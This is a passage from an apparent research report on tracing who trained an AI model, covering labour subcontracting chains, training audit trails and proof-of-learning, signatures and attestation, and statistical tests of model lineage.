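These disputes are about who was available when the agency chose a winner, not who did the work afterwards. A named engineer might spend one week on the project and then move to another customer. Many contracts include a key-personnel clause that requires the contractor to notify the buyer, or get its consent, before replacing a named person. These notices give an investigator dates and successors' names. But an engineer can keep the title and do almost none of the work without triggering a notice, so the investigator still needs to check the hours and access logs.

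Labelling companies can use recruits in a similar way. Arends and Cleary analysed thousands of job postings from Mindrift, a firm that recruits people to train AI models. They concluded that such companies promise no work and use their pools of recruits as "collateral" to win contracts from large technology firms. A firm's list of recruits it could call on may be very different from a list of the people it used.

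### Contract workers and the firms above them

Labellers and red-teamers are often the hardest people to trace, because several firms may stand between them and the developer. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites the Dutch research centre SOMO, which counted almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together used at least 30 intermediaries.

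Google's contracting chain for AI raters has at least three levels. Gulf News' *Google mass layoff* reports that, after layoffs in 2025 among people who rated its AI's answers, Google said their employers were the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic and its subcontractors. According to Outlook Business, GlobalLogic had hired some raters through third-party contractors. A rater's payslip might therefore come from a firm that has no contract with Google. Similarly, if C hires freelancers to red-team B's model and they all share C's login, B's logs will identify C but not the individual freelancers.

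In January 2023, TIME magazine's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reconstructed one such chain from hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four workers. The workers labelled text for OpenAI in Kenya as employees of Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm.

The contracts identified the customer, the task and the price. OpenAI had signed three with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, and agreed to pay $12.50 an hour. TIME also reviewed workers' payslips and put their take-home pay at roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour. A billing document covered a separate pilot project, in which Sama collected 1,400 sexual and violent images for $787.50. In another document, a labeller asked OpenAI's researchers how to classify an ambiguous passage. That question is useful evidence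 of who directed the work, because payslips and invoices would not show contact between the labeller and the researchers.

OpenAI confirmed that Sama's employees had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which it later built into ChatGPT. It said Sama was responsible for pay and mental-health support, and that OpenAI had set no productivity targets. Sama disputed the reported working conditions but not that it had done the work. It said labellers handled 70 passages per nine-hour shift, not the 150 to 250 that workers had reported, and could earn $1.46 to $3.74 an hour. It said the $12.50 also covered overheads and supervisors. The billing document classed some images in the pilot project as child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had sent additional instructions covering illegal categories only after the work had begun. OpenAI called this a miscommunication, and said it had never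 wanted such images and had not opened them.

The published figures allow a rough check of hours against output. Sama ended the contracts early, and OpenAI put their final value at about $150,000. At $12.50 an hour, that pays for 12,000 hours, or about 1,330 shifts. Sama's labelling rate would give some 93,000 passages, and the workers' rates between 200,000 and 333,000. Perrigo reports that OpenAI sent "tens of thousands", which fits Sama's figure better. The evidence is weak because several people may have labelled the same passage. Settling which rate is right would require the timesheets and the labelled files.

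A more recent investigation had contracts but could not connect them to individual workers. For Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), reporters saw $17 million of US military contracts that Appen, an Australian data company, had received between 2005 and 2020. Two of the contracts mentioned Somali. The reporters also found a man who had transcribed Somali audio for Appen from a Kenyan refugee camp at various times between 2015 and 2018. Appen's platform had not shown him who the customer was or the project manager's real name, so the reporters could not establish whether his tasks served a military contract. One military unit responded to their records request with 720 fully redacted pages, and Appen did not comment. The reporters lacked a record linking task numbers to contracts, which Appen is probably best placed to hold.

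In other cases, two companies each hold part of the evidence. Arends interviewed a Sama worker who trained Meta's AI systems in Nairobi until Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies in April 2026. By her account, Sama recorded her arrival with a biometric check and her attendance in an app called Zoho, while Meta's software tracked her breaks and productivity. Sama could show that she was at work, but an investigator would need Meta's records to see what she did there. Neither company responded to Arends.

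Payroll records can suggest that a workforce has changed when it hasn't. Ahmad (2026), in *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy*, describes how the outsourcing company Cognizant left a content-moderation project for Meta in 2020 and transferred most of its Hyderabad workforce to another subcontractor. Ahmad writes that the new employer typically inherits the same controls over the work.

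### False names and rented accounts

The checks so far work only if the person on file did the work. On labelling platforms, somebody can pass the identity check and then rent the account to another worker for a share of the pay. The problem is more serious for companies that hire remotely. US prosecutors have brought cases against people who helped North Korean IT workers take remote jobs under stolen American identities, often by keeping the employers' laptops in US homes so that the logins looked local. In such a case, the employment contract, payroll and access logs all record the same false identity.

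Platforms respond with closer surveillance. Workers on Outlier, one of Scale AI's platforms, must submit identity documents and a video of their face, according to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* (2026). Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026) adds that, under terms from August 2026, Outlier takes a screenshot about once a minute on selected projects. The privacy group noyb complained to regulators in four EU countries in October, citing up to 19 trackers. An investigation by the Paris research collective DiPLab found that the resulting file could be rebuilt into a video of a whole work session. Scale AI replied, in The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, that it uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud and pay people accurately,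 with workers' consent. A replayable session would be far better evidence of who did a task than a timesheet, but the regulators may decide that Scale AI should not have recorded it.

### When a machine does the worker's task

The right person may also pass the work to a language model. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West measured this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They paid workers $1 to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words and collected 46 distinct summaries from 44 people around 1 June 2023. A script on the page recorded every keystroke and paste.

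To detect machine-written text, the researchers trained a classifier on human summaries from an earlier study and 320 summaries they generated with ChatGPT. It was 97 per cent accurate on abstracts it had not seen in training. The classifier rated 21 of 46 summaries, or 46 per cent, more likely synthetic than not. Requiring 98 per cent confidence reduced the count to 15, or 33 per cent.

The researchers separately checked the classifier against workers' keystrokes. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. Of 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the original abstract, it labelled 10 as synthetic. This supports the estimate, but five typed summaries are too few to rule out false alarms. The familiar range of 33–46% reflects only the choice of threshold, and with sampling error included, the 95% intervals run from 20%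 to 61%. The task was also unusually easy to hand to a chatbot, and the instructions did not forbid this.

A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the rate at around 30 per cent when workers had no instructions about language models. Asking them not to use one, and disabling copy and paste to make it harder, cut the rate by about half.

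Both figures are old by the standards of AI, and the more recent evidence comes from reports rather than measurements. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom said people had lost their jobs for using AI. Reviewers had written internal instructions to judge the overall pattern rather than rely on AI detectors, and they looked for signs such as repetitive wording and very fast work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said its contracts ban language models and it removes anyone it catches using them.

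Mercor also makes contractors install time-tracking software, Futurism reports. But tracked hours are weak evidence of whose judgement went into an answer. Another contractor told Cox that they chose between a model's answers at random or deliberately picked the worst.

### Secondments and shared staff

On a secondment, an employee works for another organisation but stays on the original employer's payroll. If organisation B lends organisation A an engineer for six months, payroll records will list B as the employer, while access logs will show the engineer working on A's systems. An honest account would name both organisations. The secondment agreement should show who directed the engineer's work and when the engineer returns to B, because A may then lose the ability to repeat the work.

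The same confusion arises when one subsidiary in a corporate group employs all the staff and bills the others for their time. Researchers who split their week between a university and a company may list either affiliation, or both, on a paper. In both cases, project timesheets are usually more informative than payroll.

### What privacy law allows

EU and UK data-protection law allows a company to show staff records to an investigator if it has a lawful basis and shares no more than the purpose requires. The investigator may therefore get job titles, dates and code numbers instead of payslips. An independent accountant could inspect the originals and report only the result, such as "five of the eight were employees throughout", but the investigator would then have to trust the accountant.

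Workers are often in a better position, since they can request copies of their own data, but this right is only useful if the company answers. The Straits Times reports noyb's allegation that four Outlier workers asked for their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and received nothing. People in the UK now have a statutory right to complain directly to the organisation that holds their data (Baker McKenzie, 2026). But an EU proposal would let organisations refuse abusive requests, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints*. Employers might try to use that exception against workers who want evidence for a lawsuit or a journalist.

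Records also expire. Centrum.cz reports that Outlier's policy allows it to keep identity data for up to two years after a worker last uses the service, or longer where the law requires. After that, an investigator may find an account name but no record linking it to a person.

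## Training logs and other audit trails

An access log can show whose account started a training run, but not whether that run produced the model on sale. To check that, an investigator needs the records of the run itself. Some of these are text files that are easy to rewrite. Others contain intermediate copies of the model, which a second party can use to repeat part of the training and see whether the results match.

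### What a run leaves behind

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a training run whose records are almost all public. Their company, Gensyn, trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. In each step, the machines processed a batch of text and then adjusted the weights once.

The most familiar record is the error curve, or loss curve, which shows how badly the model predicts text as training proceeds. The beginning of the curve helps check a claim that a model started from random weights. An untrained model can do little better than guess evenly among the tokens in its vocabulary. Open-1B has 128,256 tokens, so its expected starting error is about 11.8 (the natural logarithm of 128,256). By the end of training, the error was about 2.6. If the curve of a supposed pre-training run starts at 3, the developer probably began with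 an already trained model.

Gensyn also saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, along with the code, the settings, and the exact order of the training text. On a shared cluster, a scheduling program normally records which account was used to request which machines and for how long, and logs often include the names or serial numbers of the processors. If the developer rents its machines, the cloud company has its own usage records and sends a bill.

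An error curve is a column of numbers, so a forger can type a new one. Settings files are just as easy to change, and Git, the usual program for tracking versions of code, lets programmers put any date on a change. The bill for cloud computing is harder to fake because the developer can't alter the cloud company's copy. Checkpoints are also hard to fake, because each one has to result from training the previous one on the stated data.

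Forging all these records so that they agree is much harder. Gensyn measured a speed of about 169,400 tokens a second on its 48 processors. At that speed, training on 400 billion tokens would take 27.3 days, close to the reported 27.8. The whole project occupied the machines for 29.5 days, so the Google Cloud bill should show roughly 34,000 processor-hours. Engineering problems split the run into seven parts, and the scheduler's records should have breaks in the same places. In the ministry example, the restarts from the B engineer's account should match interruptions in the error curve.

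A larger bill than expected doesn't prove that the developer hid a second run, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 operations that really used 1.5×10^25. A bill of exactly the expected size isn't conclusive either, since A could rent the right cluster for the right month and run a throwaway job on it. The checkpoints connect the other records to a particular model. So when a developer publishes logs to answer an accusation of copying, as the South Korean company Upstage did, it matters whether it publishes checkpoints with them.

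### Repeating part of the training

A verifier can check a training run by repeating parts of it. During training, the developer stores checkpoints, settings and software versions, along with a hash of each batch of data. When the run ends, the developer sends the verifier a single hash covering all these records, so that any later change to them can be detected. Only after receiving this hash, the verifier picks random segments of the run, each between two consecutive checkpoints. For each segment, the verifier loads the first checkpoint, trains on the same data with the same settings, and compares the result with the second checkpoint.

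Repeating part of a training run from a checkpoint requires more than the model's weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also stores the optimiser's running averages (which help set the size of each adjustment), the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. Without these, the repeated run can differ from the original. A company that has only received a finished model will normally have none of them, so asking for a complete checkpoint from the middle of the run is an easy first test.

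Even an honest re-run may not land on exactly the same weights, because processors round their results and the order of the sums affects the rounding. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give a small example. In a common 16-bit number format, adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 gives either 1 or 0, depending on which two numbers the chip adds first. Two models of Nvidia processor can therefore disagree about the same calculation, and the differences build up over thousands of steps. Verifiers have traditionally allowed for this with a tolerance. One version of the test accepts a segment if

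distance between the re-run and the stored checkpoint ÷ distance the weights moved in the segment < ε

where the second distance is the average of the movement in the original and in the re-run, and ε is a small number that the verifier chooses.

Checking every segment would cost about as much as the original training, so verifiers take a sample. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier checks q of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

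1 − (1 − f)^q

If 10 per cent of the segments are false (f = 0.1) and the verifier checks 20 of them (q = 20), the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. This assumes that each draw is independent. If the verifier never draws the same segment twice, the chance rises slightly, to 89 per cent when 20 of 200 segments are false. Small frauds take many more checks to find. If only 1 per cent of the segments are false, the verifier needs about 300 independent checks for a 95 per cent chance of catching one.

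A company that has copied a model may need to falsify only one segment. Suppose A fine-tunes B's finished model, then claims to have trained it from scratch. A's record starts with a checkpoint of random weights, jumps to B's weights at the second checkpoint, and continues with 98 segments of honest fine-tuning. Only one of the 99 segments is false, so checking 20 at random would find it about one time in five. The verifier should therefore always check the first segment and any segment with an unusually large change in the weights.

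### Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that a model's owner keep this kind of record as evidence of having trained the model. One intended use was to settle disputes in which several parties claim the same model. To save work, the verifier would check only the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, since a forged record was likely to contain big jumps. The paper argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as training the model honestly.

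*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) challenged proof-of-learning. In its more practical attack, the forger has the finished weights and invents a series of checkpoints leading up to them, each very close to the last. The forger also alters the data so that training on it barely moves the model. When the verifier repeats a segment of the training, the result stays near the starting checkpoint and therefore falls within the tolerance of the next fake one.

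Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack worked only with lax verification settings. One earlier test of the attack had allowed a 10 per cent difference after 100 steps, and the attack failed when they tightened this to 1 per cent after 10 steps. But they also devised attacks that worked across different settings and needed a fraction of the computation. The rule of checking the largest changes was one weakness, because it let a forger steer the verifier towards segments that would pass. They concluded that nobody could make the method provably robust without a better theory of how training behaves.

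The tolerance also makes the record poor evidence of which data the developer used. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a forger can replace data points in the log with others that produce almost the same changes to the weights.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tried to close several of these gaps with what they called proof-of-training-data. Their first defence prevents the developer from choosing the starting weights. The developer hashes the entire dataset and uses the hash to generate both the random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character of the data would change both, so a forger can't design the data around convenient starting weights.

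Their second defence uses the fact that a language model briefly becomes unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on. The verifier tests each checkpoint for this effect on the segment of training data just before it. Invented checkpoints made by interpolating between two real ones fail because they were not trained on that text. With a 1 per cent sample of the data, the new tests take 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training.

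The main experiments used a model with 124 million weights. Choi and colleagues acknowledged that the method would miss a modest amount of undeclared data added in a few segments, or a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of the data during training. This gap is bigger now than in 2023, because developers have come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning after pre-training.

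### Exact replay

Many of the attacks exploit the tolerance, so researchers have tried to remove it by making training repeatable down to the last bit. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) did this in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* across three types of Nvidia processor, for models of up to 117 million weights. Badash and colleagues have since used an ordinary CPU to reproduce exactly the matrix multiplications of several Nvidia processors, which make up most but not all of training. This works only if the verifier knows which type of processor did the original work.

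Open-1B is the largest of these efforts to cover a complete pre-training run. Gensyn's software does every sum in a fixed order and hashes the training state at every step. Anyone can repeat a step on a single machine, even a home computer, and compare the hash. No single auditor could repeat all 80,957 steps, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to share them. The software runs about five times slower than well-optimised ordinary software. By the rule of thumb for compute, Open-1B took about 4×10^21 operations. The invented model with 50 billion weights would take nearly 800 times as many, and few commercial developers would accept a fivefold slowdown for a model of that size.

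*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a less demanding arrangement. Software runs alongside the training, signs a record of every step, and replays about 1 per cent of the steps as training proceeds. On a model with 2 billion weights, it added at most 19 per cent to training time and 11 per cent to memory use. It detected nearly all data substitutions large enough to poison a model. However, the signing program runs on the developer's own machines. Its code is scrambled to resist tampering, and the practical version can be trusted only as far as that scrambling holds.

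Xia and colleagues address fine-tuning by an outside supplier, which is closer to the arrangement between A and B. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights for 100 steps and planted three falsehoods in the training record: a wrong error figure at step 19, a wrong figure for the size of the weight change at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. The verifier drew ten steps at random, accepted the first seven, and rejected the record at step 35. The random sample did not include step 19, and the audit stopped before step 51, but separate targeted checks caught both.

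That audit took about 145 seconds, against 363 seconds for the training, so checking a short run can take a substantial share of the training time. Xia and colleagues tried to shorten the audit by directing most checks to steps with odd-looking figures. In tests on a smaller model, this cut the audit time by 49 and 67 per cent when the fault was a wrong learning rate (the setting that scales each adjustment). It raised the time by 38 per cent when the fault was skipped updates, which left few odd figures. The team had set the number of checks using knowledge of where the faults were, which a real auditor would not have.

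*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) considers a different situation, in which a customer pays two suppliers to do the same training. If the results differ, the suppliers compare hashes of their checkpoints to find the step where they first diverged, then narrow the disagreement to a single operation within that step. A referee repeats only that operation to see who was wrong. The method works if at least one supplier is honest, but the customer has to pay for the training at least twice.

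### Mathematical proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets others check that a calculation was carried out correctly without seeing the private data behind it. With one, a developer would not have to hand checkpoints and training text to an auditor. But Arun and colleagues estimate that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the calculation itself, and they cite a figure of about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a model with 125 million weights.

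Fine-tuning is easier to prove because developers often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds of proving per step for a small add-on and 31.2 seconds for one twice the size. At 16.8 seconds per step, 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours to prove, but a laptop could check the combined certificate in 132 milliseconds. *OVIG* (2026) still describes proof systems as costly and difficult to deploy for routine training of large models.

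Some recent proving times are far shorter because they are for a different kind of proof. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for models from 125 million to 13 billion weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that a proof of training can certify that a finished checkpoint reaches a stated score on inputs the auditor chooses, in which case the computation required doesn't depend on the number of training steps. Such a certificate is weak evidence of who trained the model, since a company that had copied the weights could presumably produce it just as easily.

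| Method | Largest model tested | Cost to the developer | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-1B | 1.6 billion weights, full pre-training | About 5 times slower | Repeats any step on one machine |
| Training Witnesses | 2 billion weights, pre-training | Up to 19% more time | Checks a signed record |
| ReplayAudit | 7 billion weights for a full audit, 14 billion for replay alone; fine-tuning | 13–50% more time at 7 billion | Repeats random segments on matching hardware |
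| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion weights, finished checkpoint only | About 131 seconds per proof | Checks a certificate |

### What a signature attests

To sign a model file, a developer computes its hash and signs the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the developer should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact file and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't show who trained the model, because a developer could download another organisation's weights, sign them and publish them with a valid signature.

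*Sentry* (2025) describes a Google initiative to apply two existing software-security tools to models. One is Sigstore, which can tie a signature to an online account and enter it in a public log. The log shows that the signer had the file by a certain date. The other, SLSA, is a framework for recording how software was built. A signed SLSA record also specifies which process produced the file, but this information is only as reliable as the system that issued it.

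An AI bill of materials is an inventory of what went into an AI product. According to *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, by the law firm Foley, it should cover the models and their versions, the datasets, the software and any outside services. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its G7 partners issued guidance on such inventories in 2026. The base model entry may be the most useful to an investigator, because it can reveal that one organisation built its product on another's model. A signature on the inventory shows that the signer stands behind it, but not that it is correct or complete. Foley warns that a supplier's own attestation may not be enough for serious litigation or a forensic investigation.

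Grác and Ukrop, in *Unpacking AI's black box*, point out that details such as the hardware and the number of operations are often available only during training. An inventory compiled a year later may rest on memory. They add that a separate organisation may hold the details of any fine-tuning, and that most users cannot check an inventory against the model they received.

In hardware attestation, a chip signs a measurement of the software it has loaded, using a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. A valid signature shows that a genuine chip loaded that particular software. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) presents a system that also shows that a specific operation ran and that the reported output came from that operation alone. But the system can't monitor what happens in the memory of a GPU, the type of processor that does most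 of the computation in training. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for signed records of a model's whole history, likewise left specialised AI chips and training across many machines for later work. As described, neither system could attest the main part of a large training run.

### Who held the accounts, keys and machines

A valid audit trail shows that a computation took place, but even the strongest methods don't show which organisation was responsible. Suppose organisation A rents a cluster in its own name, organisation B's engineers do all the pre-training on it, and A signs the finished weights. The error curve would be real and every segment would replay exactly, but the bill and the signature would both name A.

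A company could also present another developer's audit trail as its own. Gensyn has published Open-1B's checkpoints, data and code, so another company could download them, claim the training run and pass any replay test. It could not, however, show that it had the files before Gensyn released them. A developer that sends a hash of its records to an outside party during training can later prove that it held them when few others could have.

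To connect the trail to an organisation, the investigator has to find out who holds the cloud account and who employs its administrators, its users and the people with access to the signing key. A signature is decent evidence of who signed if the key was kept in a locked hardware device with a log of its users, but if the key was in a folder that A and B shared, the signature shows only that somebody at one of the two companies signed.

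The machines used for training could provide evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's account. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, which the developer would later have to explain with a matching training record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests devices that log a sample of the traffic between machines, and sensors that measure their power use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a device that records a cluster's traffic. These proposals are mainly meant to enforce rules on large training runs, but the same records could show which building a run took place in and on what dates. An investigator would still need the lease and the staff list to establish whose run it was.

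To test whether A controls the capability, the investigator can ask A's own engineers to load a checkpoint from the middle of the run and continue training without B's help. Success would show that A has the code, the data, the complete checkpoint and people who know how to use them. It wouldn't show that A's engineers did the original work, because B may have handed everything over and taught them how to use it. If A can produce only the finished weights, the investigator will have to work from those.

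## Comparing models to find out whose weights they contain

Fine-tuning usually changes each of a model's weights only slightly. A model fine-tuned from another company's weights therefore still resembles them, and an investigator can measure the resemblance without records from either company. The aim is to establish the model's lineage, meaning which earlier model's weights, if any, its developer started from.

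A lineage test can give a false positive, indicating descent where there is none, which can lead people to accuse an honest developer of copying. It can also give a false negative, missing real descent and clearing a developer that did copy. A stricter threshold reduces false positives but usually produces more false negatives.

### Why a high similarity score can mean nothing

A common way to compare two lists of numbers, x and y, is cosine similarity:

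cos(x, y) = Σxᵢyᵢ ÷ (√Σxᵢ² × √Σyᵢ²)

The score is 1 if the lists point in exactly the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated and centred on zero. Unrelated lists can score much higher if both are centred on a positive number. Layer normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside a model, uses a list of learned multipliers in each layer, and these often cluster around a positive number.

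Two independent lists whose entries have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 have a cosine similarity of about 0.96, only because they share a nonzero mean. The product of two entries in the same position averages 1 × 1 = 1, and the square of an entry averages 1² + 0.2² = 1.04, so the similarity is about 1/1.04. Subtracting the mean from each list before comparing them brings the similarity close to zero.

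In January 2026, a rival's chief executive accused Upstage of copying a Chinese model because the two models' layer-normalisation weights were 96.8 per cent similar, and he apologised a day later (VentureSquare, *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention*). That similarity was weak evidence of copying, because independent lists of numbers with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.18 would score about the same.

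The large weight matrices are more informative because their entries average close to zero. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.998 between the open model Mistral-7B and a compressed copy of it, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

Comparing weights directly is easy to defeat. The hidden units in a layer (the intermediate values it computes) have no natural order, so anyone with the weights can swap two units, along with the weights leading into and out of them, without changing the model's answers. After enough of these swaps, a copy can score near zero for similarity to the original. *FNF* (2026) warns that reordering and rescaling units can hide a copied model from direct comparison.

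### Testing the weights

A better test first works out how similar two unrelated models would look, then checks whether the real pair looks more similar than that. Its null hypothesis is that the models are unrelated. The p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if they are unrelated, not the probability that the developer is innocent.

The null hypothesis in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) is that two models started from independent random weights. Suppose an investigator thinks A's model descends from B's. For one layer, the test pairs each hidden unit in B's model with a unit in A's, choosing the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity. If A fine-tuned B's model, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If A started from its own random weights, the pairing should be a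 random shuffle, because ordinary training favours no position over another.

The statistic is a rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference in position within each pair. With five units, the pairing 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 gives r = 0.9, while the shuffle 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 gives −0.3. Real layers have thousands of units, so even a modest correlation is very unlikely to arise by chance. The test converts r into a p-value and combines the results from all layers.

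Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same architecture, which made 210 pairs. The test detected all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for a computer to store in the usual format (below about 10^-308). One of the related models, Llemma, started from Meta's Llama 2 and trained on a further 750 billion tokens. The investigator sets the false-positive rate by choosing the threshold, so a threshold of 0.01 wrongly flags 1 per cent of unrelated pairs. This guarantee depends on how B trained its model, not on anything A says, which is useful when A is the suspect.

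Shuffling the units defeats this version too, so the team built a second test. In many language models, a layer computes two values for each hidden unit and multiplies them together. Anyone who reorders the units has to reorder both sets of values in the same way, or the model's answers change. The second test pairs one model's units with the other's twice, once using each set of values, and checks whether the two pairings agree. If the models are related, the pairings agree no matter how someone has shuffled the units. The test also works on models with different architectures and can trace individual layers. The team used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had probably kept when it made the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

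The second test has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as genuine p-values would be. It again detected every related pair. It still detected the relationship when Zhu and colleagues replaced single layers of a fine-tuned model with newly trained ones.

They then trained two models on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. At one of four checkpoints, the second test gave a p-value of 0.027, which would count as a match at the conventional 5 per cent threshold. Unrelated models will occasionally produce a result like this by chance. Because related models in these experiments had p-values below 10^-60, an investigator can set a far stricter threshold and still miss almost none of them.

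*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) helps explain why such tests work. It finds that a model's random starting weights leave a mark that survives training, and that models with different starting weights end up with different marks even when trained on identical data in the same order. A company accused of copying therefore can't easily explain a match by saying that both developers used the same public text.

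### Testing the answers alone

Many products run only behind an API, so outsiders can't inspect the weights. They can compare the models' answers instead, but this is more likely to mislead than comparing weights. For example, CodeLlama, a programming model that Meta fine-tuned from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its next-word predictions than did Amber, which its developers had trained independently.

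Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether a suspect model descends from a proposed parent by comparing both with control models, which are known not to be the suspect's parent. They give every model the same random prompts and count how often each one produces the same next token as the suspect. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the proposed parent no more often than with that control. The test finds descent only if it rejects every null hypothesis, using a stricter threshold to allow for the number of comparisons.

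Suppose A's model agrees with B's on 40 per cent of prompts and with the closest control on 36 per cent. With 500 prompts, the p-value is about 0.10, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 3,000 prompts, it is about 0.0007, which is below even the strictest threshold for ten controls (0.05/10 = 0.005).

Nikolić and colleagues ran the test on two collections with more than 600 models between them, all with 4 billion weights or fewer. With 3,000 prompts, the test was correct in 90 to 95 per cent of the cases where it identified one model as descended from another, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the models that had a parent.

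In the more varied collection, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised the share of descendants found from 56 to 77 per cent, but lowered the share of findings that were correct from 95 to 92 per cent. The larger sample also picks up weaker similarities, some of which come from similar training data. The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10 per cent of findings in that collection were correct. A medical model needs other medical models as controls, because otherwise ordinary medical vocabulary looks like descent. The study assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test.

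*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that returns a set of candidates instead of a single parent. The investigator chooses a confidence level in advance, and the set should contain every true relative with at least that probability. This suits models that may have several relatives, though a large set would be of little use in a dispute.

### Using the order of the training data

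Language models memorise text from late in training slightly better than text from earlier on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether one model is derived from another. The test checks whether the suspect model predicts later examples in the original model's training data better than earlier ones. If the original developer shuffled that data at random, a derived model should show this pattern, and an unrelated model should show it only by chance.

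The null hypothesis is that A's model is independent of B's training run, including the random order of the training examples. The test statistic is the rank correlation between the probability A's model assigns to each of B's training examples and that example's position in B's training order. The correlation is small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. The test is more sensitive if the investigator first corrects for the probability an unrelated model assigns to each example.

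The team tested 41 fine-tuned versions of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. The p-value was at most 10^-8 for all but six. A looser threshold of 10^-4 would have caught at least 38 of the 41, with a false-positive rate of one in 10,000. The three hardest cases were small models that had become much worse at predicting text than their parents, so evading the test in this way means degrading the model.

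The test also exposed an error in a developer's documentation. One Pythia model was supposed to have been trained on a version of its dataset without duplicates, but the order of the data showed, with a p-value of 10^-60, that it had almost certainly been trained on the version with duplicates. An investigator could use the same method to check whether a company's training log belongs to the finished model presented with it.

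The test requires the order of B's training data, but developers are often reluctant to disclose what they trained on. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest revealing the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. If the investigator has only text from the suspect model, one version of the test needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another needs only a few hundred, but someone must repeat the last part of B's training several times with the data reshuffled.

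| Test | What the investigator needs | Models tested | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, first version | Both sets of weights, same architecture | 21 (210 pairs) | Equal to the chosen threshold | None in 69 related pairs |
| Zhu and colleagues, second version | Both sets of weights | The same 21, plus others | No guarantee; close to the threshold in 141 unrelated pairs | None in 69 related pairs |
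| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers and suitable controls | More than 600 | 5–10% of findings | 10–20% of descendants |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Answers and the order of the training data | 41 fine-tuned models | Equal to the chosen threshold | 6 of 41 at a threshold of 10^-8 |

### Newer tools and attempts at disguise

Lineage testing has started to move from research papers into ordinary software. One example is a tool by Bin Adil and Aamir, who cite a finding that more than 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, list no parent model. The tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of downloading the full 15 gigabytes or so, and compares the sample with 37 well-known base models. It reports a match only at a probability of 0.90 or more, and describes the evidence as suggestive but inconclusive between 0.50 and 0.90.

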